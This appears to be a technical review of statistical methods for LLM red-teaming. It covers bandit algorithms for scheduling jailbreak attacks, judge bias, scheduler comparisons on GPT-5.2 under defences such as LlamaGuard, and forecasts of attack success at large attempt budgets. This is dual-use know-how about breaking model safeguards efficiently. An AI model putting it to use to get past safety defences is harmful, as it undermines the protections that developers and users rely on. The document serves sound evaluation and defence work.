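The simplest reason learning fails is that there are too many attacks for the budget. Telling an attack that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 40% of the time, with 95% confidence, takes about 130 attempts with each, or nearly 4,000 for a library of 30. A bandit doesn't need that much certainty, because choosing the 40% attack loses only about one success in ten attempts. It loses more if it misses a much better attack. Suppose a 60% attack fails on its first attempt and a 30% attack succeeds on its first. Plain epsilon-greedy will run the weaker one whenever it isn't choosing at random, until some other attack has a better average. With ε = 0.1 and 30 attacks, it will then pick the stronger one at random only about once in 300 attempts. In the Bombay study, the algorithms that see one result at a time did much worse when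 they had no learning set and only the 1,239 test requests, or about 18 per attack.

If the goals vary in difficulty, an attack's record depends on which goals it was tried on. Random order solves this when each goal gets one attempt, but it doesn't remove the bias described earlier, which comes from stopping work on each goal at the first success.

An attack can look weaker than it is if it only gets the goals another attack failed to break. Suppose half the goals are easy and half are hard. Attack A breaks 90% of the easy goals and 10% of the hard ones, or 50% overall, while B breaks 95% and 30%, or 62.5% overall. If A always goes first, 90% of the goals left for B are hard, and B's success rate drops to 36.5%, below A's 50%. An algorithm that pools all results, as the Thompson rule in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* does, will therefore tend to keep A in front. This only wastes some calls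 when every goal can get both attacks, but if the tester later cuts the limit to one attempt per goal, they will pick A, the weaker attack.

One remedy is to choose which attack goes first using only the results of first attempts. A tester can also run a separate bandit for each place in the order, as Streeter and Golovin's online algorithm does. The bandit for second place then learns which attack works best after the first has failed. But each bandit has fewer results to learn from.

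In the Bombay study, the three algorithms that took the goal's wording into account scored lower than the two bandits that didn't, although using the wording should also help. Shukla and colleagues say the reason isn't clear, but they suspect the way they turned the wording into numbers.

### A target that changes

A long record makes an algorithm slow to react when the developer updates the target. If an attack has succeeded in 40 of 50 attempts and an update then blocks it completely, its average success rate doesn't fall to 50% until it has failed 30 more times. Counting only the last 20 attempts would bring the average down to 50% after at most ten failures, but would make the estimates noisier when nothing has changed. An attack that an update makes stronger is harder to spot, because the algorithm may rarely run it.

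EXP3's guarantee covers any sequence of results, but it doesn't solve this problem. Suppose attack A succeeds 80% of the time before an update and never after it, and attack B does the reverse. If the update comes halfway through the test, either attack alone succeeds 40% of the time. EXP3 guarantees a result close to that 40%, while switching from A to B at the update would give 80%. No algorithm can guarantee a result close to that of the best possible switching for every sequence.

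If the tester knows when the model was updated, the simplest approach is to treat the new version as a new target and restart with a light prior. In the Amazon competition, the defending teams improved their models between tournaments. Horal and colleagues' success rate fell from 34.9% in the second tournament to 12.3% in the third, although they had refined their attacks and added the category planner. Unannounced changes are harder to handle. Shukla and colleagues found that success rates on Grok varied considerably with the settings and even with the time of day.

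### Results that arrive late

With 20 parallel workers, a bandit makes 20 choices before the first result arrives. UCB has no randomness, so it gives all 20 workers the same attack. Counting unfinished attempts in nᵢ and n fixes this. In the earlier example, where B scored 0.95 and A scored 0.81, each unfinished attempt with B shrinks B's bonus, so the first five workers get B and the sixth gets A. Thompson sampling spreads its choices without this correction because it makes a new random draw for each worker.

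Delays can also favour one attack over another. If each call takes ten seconds, a one-call attack returns a result in ten seconds, while a 30-call conversation takes five minutes. Early in the test, the algorithm has plenty of results for the quick attack and none for the slow one. Refusals are often shorter than harmful answers and may come back sooner, so the first results can make every attack look weaker than it is. Waiting for a whole batch to finish before updating removes both problems but leaves some workers idle.

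### A judge that favours one attack

A bandit algorithm favours the attacks that the judge most often marks as successful, so it will favour an attack whose failures are often marked as successes. Suppose attack A really succeeds 30% of the time and attack B 10%, and the judge recognises 90% of real successes from both. The judge raises false alarms on 5% of A's failures but on 30% of B's, perhaps because B produces long answers that look harmful but contain nothing useful. A's measured rate is 0.9 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 30.5%, and B's is 0.9 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 36%. With more attempts, the algorithm chooses B more consistently, even though B yields only a third as many real successes as A.

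In Zhang and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, Foot-in-the-Door and Crescendo tied when each used its own judge, but Crescendo was far ahead when three judges had to agree that an attack had succeeded. A bandit algorithm that relied on the attacks' own judges would have rated them equally.

Horal and colleagues chose their judge for malicious code to limit false alarms, which would have steered the planner towards the wrong attacks. They rejected a candidate that caught 98.8% of the malicious code because only 62.5% of the answers it flagged were malicious. The judge they chose caught just 75% of the malicious code but was right about 88.2% of the answers it flagged.

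Their planner may have favored the weaker attack anyway. Against one defender in the second tournament, it ran the utility coding attack 111 times and code translation 69 times. By the competition's scoring, utility coding succeeded 25.2% of the time and code translation 43.5%. The planner relied on the team's judge and the probing stage, so a difference between the judge's scoring and the competition's could explain its choice, as could bad luck in probing. A tester can guard against a biased judge by having a person or a second judge check a sample of each attack's reported successes before most of the budget goes to the leading attack.

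## Four schedulers compared on the same attack library

A scheduler can choose attacks using past success rates, a language model's judgement of which attack suits a goal, and results from the current test. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* compares these three sources on the same 30 attacks, which Fang and colleagues rebuilt. Each scheduler had up to five attempts per goal against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2. The paper then repeats the test on GPT-5.2 with each of the three defences described earlier (Backtranslation, SmoothLLM and LlamaGuard).

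The test used the 100 goals in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories of misuse. The 50 separate goals used to set the priors came from an older list, AdvBench. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18% of its goals also come from AdvBench, so the priors may fit this test slightly better than they would fit an unrelated list.

### How each one picks the next attack

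The *static order* runs the attacks from the highest past success rate to the lowest, in the same sequence for every goal. *Language-model ranking* uses GPT-4o to reorder the attacks for each goal. *Thompson sampling* starts from the light prior described earlier and updates it as results come in. The *combined scheduler* adjusts GPT-4o's order using results from earlier goals.

The adjustment works as follows. The attack that GPT-4o ranks in place j gets 31 − j points, so first place is worth 30 and last place 1. The scheduler then adds

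ln[(1 + successes) / (1 + failures)],

counting that attack's results on all earlier goals, and runs the attacks from the highest total to the lowest.

Because the logarithm grows slowly, results can move an attack only a few places. Seven failures and no successes lower it by two places, and 99 failures lower it by fewer than five. If GPT-4o ranks an attack tenth or lower on every goal, that attack will never run in a 100-goal test with five attempts per goal, even if the attacks ranked above it always fail.

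The formula also makes the scheduler more likely to try new attacks when most attempts fail. An attack that has succeeded 30 times in 100 loses almost one place, while an untried attack loses nothing. This is useful against a strong defence, where even the best attack may fail more than half the time.

### Results with priors

Each cell gives the percentage of goals broken on the first attempt, then within five.

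| Target | Static order | Language-model ranking | Thompson sampling | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92 → 99 | 92 → 99 | 86.2 → 99 | 92 → 99 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 59 → 90 | 59 → 90 | 49.8 → 87 | 55 → 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36 → 77 | 39 → 79 | 43.2 → 77.6 | 44 → 79.8 |
| GPT-5.2 + Backtranslation | 12 → 62 | 31 → 67 | 25.4 → 62.2 | 39 → 67 |
| GPT-5.2 + SmoothLLM | 27 → 51 | 27 → 54 | 26.2 → 54.8 | 27.6 → 55 |
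| GPT-5.2 + LlamaGuard | 3 → 19 | 5 → 28 | 5.4 → 25.4 | 14 → 34.6 |

On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single attack broke 92 of the 100 goals, so a better schedule could add almost nothing. The static order tried other attacks on only the remaining eight, so a developer would learn very little about how many different weaknesses the model has.

Thompson sampling did worse than the static order on the first attempt against both DeepSeek and Gemma. Its light prior lets a weaker attack go first fairly often, which hurts when the past ranking is still right.

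The researchers say they chose DeepSeek, Gemma and GPT-5.2 to represent low, medium and high attack success. Their results run in the opposite order, since the static order broke 99% of goals on DeepSeek, 90% on Gemma and 77% on GPT-5.2. Both could be right, because the labels refer to the AdvBench goals, but the labels are probably reversed. Scheduling helped most on GPT-5.2, the hardest undefended target, which a reader who relied on the labels would think was the easiest.

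On undefended GPT-5.2, the combined scheduler broke 79.8% of goals within five attempts and the static order broke 77%. This 2.8-point gain could easily be luck. With 100 goals, a rate of 77% has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 100), or 4.2 points. If the two schedulers had used separate lists of goals, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.8 points.

The schedulers used the same goals, and a goal that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so some of the luck cancels out when their scores are compared. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing results question by question for this reason. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models this way and found that the standard error of the difference was usually about the same as that of a single score, which here would be about four points. Wang's data come from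 tests of correct answers, and two schedulers drawing on the same attacks may agree more closely than two models do, which would make the standard error smaller. But even with a standard error of two points, a gain of 2.8 would be weak evidence.

The gains under LlamaGuard and Backtranslation are much harder to attribute to chance. Under LlamaGuard, the combined scheduler broke 15.6 percentage points more of the goals within five attempts than the static order did, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors even if the two had been tested on separate lists. Under Backtranslation, it led by 27 points on the first attempt, or about 4.6 standard errors. Under SmoothLLM, all four schedulers finished within four points of one another.

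All these rates depend on a judge that the study does not name. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with human experts, and the judge that agreed most often with the experts still flagged 11.6% of harmless responses as harmful. If false alarms were independent, five failed attempts at that rate would produce at least one false success 46% of the time. The false-alarm rate under LlamaGuard must have been much lower, because the static order broke only 19% of goals there, including any false successes. The rates on undefended models are too high to rule out a false-alarm rate of 11.6%.

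### When the past ranking goes stale

LlamaGuard cut the static order's success rate within five attempts from 77% to 19%. The attack that now worked best was seventh in the past ranking, so the static order never reached it in its five attempts per goal.

The static order broke 19% of goals within three attempts. Its fourth and fifth attacks broke no more, wasting 162 attempts on the 81 unbroken goals.

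Average success across the whole library changed much less. The researchers scored each goal's difficulty as the share of the 30 attacks that fail on it, then compared the 50 AdvBench goals with the 100 test goals. The distance between the two distributions was 0.012 without a defence and 0.083 under LlamaGuard, measured as the average amount that goals' scores would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. The average success rate over all 30 attacks can't differ by more than this distance, so under LlamaGuard it was at most about eight points lower on the test goals than on the AdvBench goals. The static order lost 58 points because the drop was concentrated in the few attacks it relied on.

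Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, found that attack rankings also changed under a very different defence. They tested nine attacks on three open models, then steered each model away from opening words that tended to lead to harmful answers, and the strongest attacks did not always stay strongest. This defence is a research tool that needs access to the model's internal scores, but the result suggests that the problem isn't limited to LlamaGuard or this library.

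Language-model ranking helped under Backtranslation even though the published prompt doesn't mention the defence. Its first-attempt success rate was only three points higher than the static order's without a defence, but 19 points higher with Backtranslation (31% to 12%). This is probably because the static order starts every goal with the same attack, so nearly every first attempt fails when that attack is blocked. GPT-4o probably didn't predict which attacks would be blocked, but it can start different goals with different attacks, so fewer first attempts fail when one attack stops working.

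To test this explanation, a tester could keep the past success rates but rotate among several kinds of attack for the first attempt, without using a language model. If that did as well as the GPT-4o scheduler, the benefit would come from variety rather than from GPT-4o's analysis of the attacks. The study doesn't include this control.

Feedback then improved on GPT-4o's order, raising first-attempt success from 31% to 39% under Backtranslation and from 5% to 14% under LlamaGuard. These averages include the early goals, when the scheduler had learned little, so feedback might help more in a longer test.

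Even the best schedule only reorders the attacks already in the library. Chao and colleagues point out that attacks carried over from undefended models give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve against a defence. An attack designed specifically to get past LlamaGuard might succeed on far more than 34.6% of the goals.

### Starting without priors

The researchers also removed the past success rates and repeated the test on the three undefended models. The static order became random, GPT-4o ranked the attacks from their descriptions alone, and Thompson sampling started with every success rate equally likely.

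| Target | Random order | Language-model ranking | Thompson sampling | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 → 83 | 47 → 96 | 78 → 96 | 47 → 97 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 18 → 74 | 34 → 82 | 47 → 80 | 50 → 82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 → 19 | 20 → 55 | 40 → 64 | 32 → 61 |

On GPT-5.2, success within five attempts was 77% with the static order and 19% with the random one. The 19% may depend heavily on one unlucky shuffle, so the gap is weaker evidence for priors than its size suggests.

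The researchers most likely used a single random order for all the goals, and a weak attack happened to come first. The share of goals broken by the random order rose more than threefold between one attempt and three, from 15% to 72% on DeepSeek and from 18% to 62% on Gemma. If the researchers had averaged over many random orders, each position would have had the same average success rate, so three attempts could have broken at most three times as many goals as one.

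The GPT-5.2 rates of 5%, 10% and 19% after one, three and five attempts are within this limit, but they probably come from the same procedure. Another shuffle could have given a very different result.

The researchers could calculate the true average without running any more attempts. Their difficulty scores already require results for all 30 attacks on every goal. If m of the 30 attacks break a goal, the chance that five attacks chosen at random include at least one of them is

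1 − C(30 − m, 5) / C(30, 5),

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attacks from n. For a goal that three attacks break, this is 43%. Averaging the formula over the 100 goals would give the expected result of a random order.

The other no-prior results may also come from single runs. An average over five runs of 100 goals is a multiple of 0.2 points, so decimals are expected, and many of the main results for Thompson sampling and the combined scheduler have them. Without priors, all 18 published rates for these two schedulers are whole numbers. The language-model ranking results in the main comparison are also all whole numbers, although the researchers describe them as averages over five runs.

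With that caution, Thompson sampling did well without priors. On GPT-5.2 it broke 40% of goals on the first attempt, slightly more than the static order did with priors. On DeepSeek it reached 78%, while the combined scheduler reached only 47%, the same as GPT-4o's ranking alone. This can happen because, under the scoring formula, a few successes aren't enough to move a strong attack to first place if GPT-4o ranks it well below the top. The tester can multiply the feedback term by a larger number, but the researchers set this multiplier to 1.

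Attack descriptions are also a weak guide to what will work on a particular model. Fang and colleagues found that attacks using structured formats succeeded 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1, compared with 26.0% for attacks that disguise the wording. On GPT-OSS-120B, the structured attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time.

### Changing the order of the goals

The researchers ran Thompson sampling and the combined scheduler with the same five orders of goals to measure how much the order affects schedulers that learn during the test. Between runs, they cleared everything the schedulers had learned.

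Thompson sampling's success rate within five attempts varied across the orders by 2 to 8 points, depending on the target, including 8 points under SmoothLLM and 7 under LlamaGuard. Under LlamaGuard it beat the static order by an average of 6.4 points, so a tester who ran it only once could see a much larger gain or almost none.

The combined scheduler varied by only 0 to 2 points. The researchers credit GPT-4o's guidance, but some of this stability comes directly from the formula, which keeps attacks close to their original places whatever happens in the test. This makes the results more repeatable but can also hold back a strong attack, as it may have done on DeepSeek.

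These spreads don't capture all the uncertainty. Wang distinguishes variation in a model's answers from variation due to the choice of questions. Repeating a test can average out the variation in answers, but only new questions can show how much the choice of questions mattered. All five orders used the same 100 goals, so a small spread doesn't mean another list would give the same result.

### What the ranking costs

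The table compares average tokens per goal. The ranking tokens come on top of the combined scheduler's attack tokens.

| Target | Static order | Thompson sampling | Combined: attacks | Combined: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,366 | 813 | 1,446 | 11,242 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 7,979 | 7,210 | 8,175 | 12,229 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,535 | 2,426 | 2,446 | 11,885 |
| GPT-5.2 + Backtranslation | 4,290 | 4,341 | 2,715 | 9,338 |
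| GPT-5.2 + SmoothLLM | 4,563 | 3,987 | 5,001 | 11,121 |
| GPT-5.2 + LlamaGuard | 13,321 | 11,557 | 10,731 | 11,817 |

On undefended GPT-5.2, the combined scheduler saved 1,089 attack tokens per goal but used 11,885 to get the ranking, so its total token use was about four times the static order's. Thompson sampling saved slightly more attack tokens and needed no ranking.

The difference in money is smaller, because about 90% of the ranking's input came from a cache. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching in the API* (2024) lists GPT-4o input at $2.50 per million tokens, or $1.25 when cached. If all the ranking tokens were input, ranking one goal would cost about 1.6 cents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* lists that model at $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. If all the attack tokens went through GPT-5.2, the saving would be between 0.2 and 1.5 cents per goal, slightly less than the cost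 of the ranking even at the upper end.

But ranking all 100 goals would cost only about $1.60, which is worthwhile if it finds more failures. Under LlamaGuard, the combined scheduler broke about nine more goals than Thompson sampling for roughly that price. On DeepSeek, spending the same amount broke no additional goals.

OpenAI typically clears the cache after five to ten minutes without use. GPT-4o's rankings don't depend on the test results, so the tester can keep the discount by ranking every goal in one batch before the first attempt.

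Fewer attempts don't always mean fewer attack tokens. Under SmoothLLM, the combined scheduler reduced the average from 3.57 attempts per goal to 3.25 but used about 10% more attack tokens than the static order. On DeepSeek, Thompson sampling made slightly more attempts than the static order but used 40% fewer tokens.

These totals exclude the attempts used to measure the priors. Running 30 attacks on 50 goals takes 1,500 attempts for each target, while the static order needed 260 to test undefended GPT-5.2 on all 100 goals. The priors add few or no attempts per test if a tester already has them or can use them for many tests. For a single test of a new model, the same 1,500 attempts would allow 15 per goal, three times the study's limit.

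## Predicting from a short test what a longer one would find

Even a tester who can afford 15 attempts per goal sees much less than an attacker who automates the work and makes 1,000. Running all 1,000 is usually too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result from a shorter test.

The success rate on a single attempt isn't enough to predict the rate over many attempts. Claude Opus 4.5's rates were 4.7% at one attempt and 63.0% at 100. If every goal had an independent 4.7% chance of breaking on each attempt, 100 attempts would break 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰, or 99% of them. If 4.7% of goals always broke and the rest never did, 100 attempts would still break only 4.7%. Both cases have the same single-attempt rate, so nobody can work out OpenAI's missing figures at 100 attempts from its single-attempt results alone.

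### Goals of unequal difficulty

Let p be the chance that one attempt breaks a given goal, and suppose that repeated attempts are independent. All N attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Averaging over the goals gives the expected success rate, which is ASR@B with attempts in place of target calls:

ASR@N = 1 − E[(1 − p)ᴺ].

Suppose half the goals have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.001. After 100 attempts, nearly all the easy goals have broken, but only 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, of the hard ones, so about 55% have broken overall. The average p is 0.0505, and using it for every goal would predict that over 99% had broken.

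| Attempts per goal | Goals broken | Prediction from the average p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 33.1% | 40.4% |
| 50 | 52.2% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 54.8% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 81.6% | 100.0% |

The average p gives too high a prediction for any N above 1 unless all goals are equally hard. The easy goals break early, so later attempts go to the hard ones. After 50 failures on a goal, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is about 0.15%, down from 5% at the start. The share of goals broken rises only from 52% to 55% between 50 and 100 attempts but would reach 82% at 1,000, so a small gain between 50 and 100 doesn't mean the attack is near its limit.

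Estimating p separately for each goal has the opposite fault. If the tester makes 100 attempts on each goal, about 90% of the hard goals produce no successes. Their measured p is zero, which implies they will never break. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is then about 55%, no higher than the rate at 100 attempts.

Using a long test to estimate what a shorter one would find is much easier than the reverse. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) takes M recorded attempts on a goal, of which k succeeded, and calculates the chance that N of them, chosen at random, include a success. It uses the same formula that gave the expected result of a random attack order, 1 − C(M − k, N)/C(M, N). The first success comes at position (M + 1)/(k + 1) on average. With four successes in 100 attempts, ten attempts chosen at random have a 35% chance of including a success, and the first success comes at about the twentieth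 attempt on average. Neither formula applies to budgets larger than M.

### Extending the curve

The practice of extrapolating these curves goes back to *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which fitted the results of its attack with a power law:

−ln(ASR@N) = aN⁻ᵇ.

This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so a tester can fit it to early results and extend it. If an attack breaks 20% of goals within 10 attempts and 50% within 100, the line predicts 74% within 1,000. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* used the method to forecast success from a tenth of the samples. The line fitted well for many models, though success on GPT-4o seemed to rise slightly faster than predicted.

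*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the power law and a way to estimate it from fewer attempts. Its method, SABER, assumes that p varies between goals according to a Beta(α, β) distribution, which describes how many goals are easy and how many are hard. Thompson sampling uses the same family of distributions to represent uncertainty about one attack's success rate.

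Averaging (1 − p)ᴺ over this distribution gives the exact share of goals that remain unbroken:

1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions. For large N, this simplifies to

ASR@N ≈ 1 − CN⁻ᵅ, with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

When the success rate is close to 100%, this is nearly the same curve as the 2024 power law, with b = α.

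Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by 10⁻ᵅ. This leaves a tenth of the previously unbroken goals still unbroken if α = 1, and about 40% if α = 0.4. A small α therefore means that the unbroken share falls slowly because many goals have a p close to zero. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, risk grows slowly when α is small, although they write at one point that it grows rapidly.

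To use SABER, the tester runs the attack n times on each goal and counts the successes. A standard fitting program then finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. A goal with no successes counts as evidence that its p is small, without forcing it to zero. The forecast starts from the success rate measured at n attempts:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)ᵅ.

If 100 attempts per goal break 60% of goals and the fitted α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1⁰·⁴, or 84%. In the earlier example with two groups of goals, p doesn't follow a Beta distribution, but SABER would still forecast about 79% at 1,000 attempts, compared with a true figure of 82%. Estimating p separately for each goal gives 55%.

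The same formula can also estimate how many attempts would reach a chosen success rate, but this estimate is much more sensitive to α. If the success rate is 60% at 100 attempts, reaching 95% takes about 18,000 attempts when α is 0.4 and 6,400 when it is 0.5. The same change in α raises the forecast success rate at 1,000 attempts only from 84% to 87%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench goals with three attacks, two targets and two judges. They made 100 attempts per goal, forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts, and compared the forecast with the measured rate. The table gives the results for one of the judges. ADV-LLM is a model trained to write text to add to a request, and Jailbreak-R1 is trained to rewrite the request.

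| Attack | Target | Measured at 1,000 | SABER | Goal-by-goal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.2% | 70.0% | 58.9% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Best-of-N | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| Best-of-N | Llama-3.1-8B | 88.0% | 88.9% | 65.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 98.4% | 97.9% | 90.3% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 92.7% | 90.6% | 73.3% |

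Across all 12 combinations, SABER's forecasts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the goal-by-goal estimate. SABER's largest error was 6.05 points, for Best-of-N on GPT-4.1-mini.

The average error is low partly because six of the 12 measured rates were above 97%, which leaves little room for a forecast to be wrong. On the other six, SABER's average error was about 2.5 points and the goal-by-goal estimate's was about 17. SABER's forecasts were too low in nine of the 12 cases and too high in only two, so a developer who relied on them would tend to underestimate an attacker slightly.

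Shorter tests also worked. With 50 attempts per goal, forecasts for 1,000 attempts had an average error of 2.3 points. In one case, ten attempts per goal gave a forecast of 93.05% at 50 attempts, and the measured rate was 93.3%. Using fewer goals reduced accuracy more. With 40 goals instead of 159, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

Forecasts of how many attempts it would take to reach a given success rate are harder to judge. Feng and colleagues made 200 attempts per goal and predicted how many it would take for the rate to reach 95%. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. All of these numbers are less than two and a half times the 200 attempts already made, so the test doesn't show how accurate the method would be for a forecast of 18,000.

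A scheduler usually makes more attempts on some goals than on others. SABER can handle this because its fit uses each goal's own number of attempts, and it can also use goals on which work stopped at the first success. Its forecast errors grew when Feng and colleagues varied the number of attempts at random between goals. For Best-of-N on GPT-4.1-mini, with an average of 50 attempts per goal, SABER forecast a success rate of 78.3% at 200 attempts, and the measured rate was 83.3%. The researchers didn't test a schedule that gives more attempts to goals that look promising.

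### Where the curve flattens

A Beta distribution gives every goal some chance of breaking, so SABER's curve always approaches 100% in the end. Some goals may be unbreakable with a given attack, for example because a filter always catches it. If a share π of the goals is unbreakable, the curve becomes

ASR@N ≈ (1 − π)(1 − CN⁻ᵅ),

and levels off at 1 − π.

A short test can rarely distinguish an unbreakable goal from a very hard one. A goal with p = 0.0001 has a 99% chance of surviving 100 attempts, but a 63% chance of breaking within 10,000. The choice between the two versions of the formula therefore depends mostly on what one assumes about the goals that the test never broke.

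*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that the power law changes to faster, exponential growth when N is very large. *Escaping Alignment* finds that this change is consistent with the limited number of goals in the datasets. A finite list has a hardest goal, and once that goal is likely to break, the unbroken share falls much faster than any power law. This happens in the two-group example, where practically every goal has broken at 10,000 attempts, but SABER's forecast from 100 attempts would be only about 90%.

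The point where the curve flattens depends on the target. ADV-LLM broke 94.4% of goals on Llama-3.1-8B within 20 attempts, 96.4% within 50 and 99.3% within 1,000. On GPT-4.1-mini, with the same judge, it had broken only 62.5% after 200 attempts and was still gaining, reaching 72.2% at 1,000. In *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026), attacks eventually broke all 50 HarmBench goals on each of three open models and 45 of the 50 (90%) on gpt-oss-120b. The remaining five could be unbreakable or just slow to break.

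The point at which the success rate flattens also depends on the attack, so a single point can't serve for a whole library of attacks. In He and colleagues' tests, ReNeLLM was close to its limit after ten calls, when Best-of-N had not yet reached half of its final rate.

### Runs that stop before anything fails

SABER forecasts a rate over many goals, whereas *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) makes a prediction for each prompt. It defines *time-to-unsafe-sampling*, T, as the number of responses a model generates until the first unsafe one. If responses are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, the average T is 1/p. The definition still makes sense, and the method remains valid, when one response influences the next.

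Many runs are censored, meaning that testing stops before the target gives an unsafe response. If a tester stops after ten safe responses, the tester knows only that T is at least 11. Leaving such runs out makes the target look worse than it is, because only the prompts that quickly drew an unsafe response remain. Treating the eleventh response as unsafe also makes the target look worse.

Davidov and colleagues therefore calculate a lower bound L instead of predicting T itself. They choose L so that the first unsafe response comes no earlier than response L for at least 90% of new prompts. The tester can choose a guarantee level other than 90%. With p = 0.01, for example, the highest possible bound is 11, because the chance of ten safe responses in a row is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. With p = 0.001, it is 106. Both are about a tenth of the average T, so the bound is cautious and a poor estimate of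 when the model will fail.

The method has two stages. First, a prediction model learns from past runs to estimate, for any prompt, the number of responses within which a given share of runs would fail. These estimates may be wrong, so the second stage checks them on separate prompts and selects the largest share for which the target fails earlier than estimated on no more than 10% of those prompts. The estimates for that share become the bounds. The prediction model can then give a new prompt its bound without calling the target.

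The check needs calls, and some prompts need many more than others. Davidov and colleagues either run a prompt up to a set length, taken from the prediction model, or don't run it at all. Their estimator can't use a run that stops short of the bound it is meant to check. If prompt i has run length fᵢ and gets run with probability πᵢ, it counts with weight 1/πᵢ. The method chooses the probabilities that

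minimize the average of 1/πᵢ, subject to Σ fᵢπᵢ ≤ B,

where B is the total budget. Large weights make the result noisy, because a few runs then stand for many.

The solution makes πᵢ proportional to 1/√fᵢ, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose there are 100 prompts with a run length of 25 and 100 with a run length of 400, and the budget is 12,500 responses. The best plan runs every short prompt and runs each long one with probability 0.25. This uses 2,500 responses on the short prompts and about 10,000 on the long ones, and the average weight is 2.5. If every prompt had the same probability of being run, the average weight would be 3.4 for the same budget.

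Each long run then counts four times. If 5 of the 100 short prompts and 5 of the 25 long ones fail too early, the weighted rate is (5 + 4 × 5)/200, or 12.5%. An unweighted count gives 10/125, or 8%, and would lead the tester to accept bounds that miss the 90% level.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 sentence beginnings. A small Llama model completed them, and a classifier checked the results for toxic language. The bounds from the optimized allocation held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget and rose as the budget grew. The bounds from a simpler allocation that ignored differences between prompts often failed at small budgets.

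The savings apply only to the checking stage. Training the prediction model took 500 responses for each of about 50,000 prompts, or roughly 25 million of the 30 million responses in the experiment. The formal guarantee also needs many prompts. It takes off

√[(2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ) / n]

from the guarantee level, where n is the number of prompts in the check, γ is the largest weight, and δ is the accepted chance that the check itself misleads. With γ = 4 and δ = 5%, the loss is about 7 percentage points for 20,000 prompts but 74 for 200. A tester with 200 goals would be left with a guarantee of about 16%, even if the bounds worked much better in practice.

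The 90% is also an average over all prompts, so a tester who picks the prompts with the highest bounds can't assume that 90% of those bounds hold.

### Deciding during a conversation

Davidov and colleagues have to fix the length of every run before it starts. If they looked at the responses and then chose when to stop, the stopping point could depend on how close the target was to failing, and their correction would no longer work. They therefore can't save calls by abandoning a conversation that is making no progress.

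Feldman and Romano (2026) address this problem in *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* with DAPRO, a method that decides during a conversation whether to continue it. Such a rule can use everything that has happened so far, as long as the final decision is a random draw with a known probability. Weighting can then make up for the conversations that were stopped.

Suppose that after five turns, 60 of 100 conversations look promising and 40 don't. The tester continues all 60 and continues each of the other 40 with probability 0.25, so about ten go on. By turn 20, 30 of the promising conversations and two of those ten have broken the target. Each of the ten represents four conversations, itself and three that the tester stopped.

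| Treatment of the 30 stopped conversations | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 32 / 100 | 32% |
| Leave them out | 32 / 70 | 46% |
| Let the ten that continued stand for them | (30 + 4 × 2) / 100 | 38% |

On average, the weighted rate equals the rate the tester would have found by running all 100 conversations to turn 20. Stopping 30 of them early saves up to 450 turns.

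When there are several decisions about whether to continue a conversation, their probabilities multiply. A conversation that had a 0.5 chance of continuing after turn five, and the same chance after turn ten, had a 0.25 chance of getting past turn ten, so it also counts four times.

Every unpromising conversation needs some chance of continuing. If the tester stops all 40, no weighting can recover their success rate, because none of them ran to the end. Very small probabilities are nearly as bad, because a conversation that had a 1% chance of continuing counts as 100 successes if it breaks the target. The tester also needs to record the probabilities, which rules out stopping conversations on a hunch.

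Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, reduce the noise by filling in the missing results with a prediction. Their work sets upper bounds on how many steps an AI agent needs to finish a task, and the tasks arrive one at a time. Each task runs up to its bound with probability π, and otherwise the tester skips it. If the prediction model puts the chance of exceeding the bound at ρ, the method records

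- ρ if the task didn't run,
- ρ(1 − 1/π) if it ran and finished within the bound,
- 1/π + ρ(1 − 1/π) if it ran and exceeded the bound.

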